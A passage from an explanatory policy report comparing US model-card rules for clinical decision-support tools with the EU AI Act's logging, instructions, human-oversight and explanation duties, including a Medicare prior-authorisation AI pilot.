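Removing the requirement saves developers work but may create more for hospitals. Suppose a card takes a developer 200 hours to prepare, and each hospital without one would spend 10 hours getting the same facts. If 100 hospitals want those facts, the card saves 800 hours overall. If only five do, it adds 150 hours of work. The result therefore depends more on how many purchasing committees use the cards than on how many doctors do.

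AMIA points out that existing developers had already added the cards and mainly had to maintain them. New developers would still have had to create them, and ONC expects lower barriers to entry to give hospitals more choice.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 items in their purchase contracts, and again with every model update. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. AMIA feared that developers might start charging extra for features they no longer had to provide, and that smaller organisations might not be able to afford them.

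In response to the complaint about uneven regulation, California argues that ONC should not lower its standards to match those for uncertified products. The government could also have evened out the rules by extending the duty to other companies, although ONC's certification programme covers only developers who choose to take part.

The other federal protections do not fully replace the cards. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and AMIA says that recent FDA guidance has narrowed the agency's oversight further. The nondiscrimination rule requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs such as race, sex or age. California argues that providers will find this harder without model cards. They will still be responsible for discrimination but will have less information to help them detect it.

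### Separate duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets separate disclosure requirements for different readers. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

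| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically log relevant events throughout its lifetime | Investigating and monitoring |
| 13 | Instructions state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and where appropriate its performance for particular groups | Choosing a system and using it properly |
| 14 | People can understand the system's limits, stay aware of overreliance, override its outputs and stop it | Making a decision |
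| 86 | People significantly affected by certain decisions can get an explanation from the deployer | Contesting a decision |

None of the first three duties applies yet. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so people may struggle to use it before the new dates. It is therefore too early to tell whether Europe's approach works better than the American one.

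Article 13 requires figures for a system's accuracy. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment on AI advice, where people guessed incomes, such figures barely helped with individual decisions. A hospital could still find them useful for comparing two tools.

Article 14 requires more than disclosure, since people must also be able to override or stop the system. Its provision on overreliance may be harder to put into practice because, as Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggests, knowing about a danger doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Regulators would learn more by asking deployers how many planted errors their staff catch than by asking whether the staff were warned.

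### Records for investigators

This evidence about doctors and buyers doesn't show whether a law should require logs. Logs may have few readers until something goes wrong, but an investigator who needs one can't create it after the fact.

Nonalgorithmic gives the example of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which is testing AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The AI was not necessarily wrong about these, because a system may be designed to leave doubtful requests to people. But the figure shows how much patients depended on the review, and a model card written before the test began could not have included it.

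The Medicare case also shows that keeping records is not enough if nobody outside can see them. In the first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. It did not announce the demands, and the public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

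Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have more freedom to decide which events are relevant, and a log that omits an agent's tool calls may be of little use to an investigator.

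### Explanations for people affected by a decision

A rejected borrower needs an explanation that helps them spot a mistake in their records or decide whether to appeal. Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The experiments that found little benefit from explanations mostly measured whether they helped someone make a correct decision. They did not test whether explanations help people find errors or decide whether to appeal, so they provide little reason to abandon this right.

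The right to an explanation covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient may therefore be entitled to an explanation when an AI system helped decide their priority in an emergency department, but not when AI in a medical device helped diagnose them. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

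The wording also allows an explanation that is true but unhelpful. If the bank replies that its AI system produced a credit score and that low income was a main element, the applicant still doesn't know that a different postcode would have changed the result. A court might decide that the postcode was also a main element, but the applicant would first have to suspect that it mattered. A stronger duty would require the bank to rerun disputed applications, changing one input at a time, and report any change that reversed the decision.
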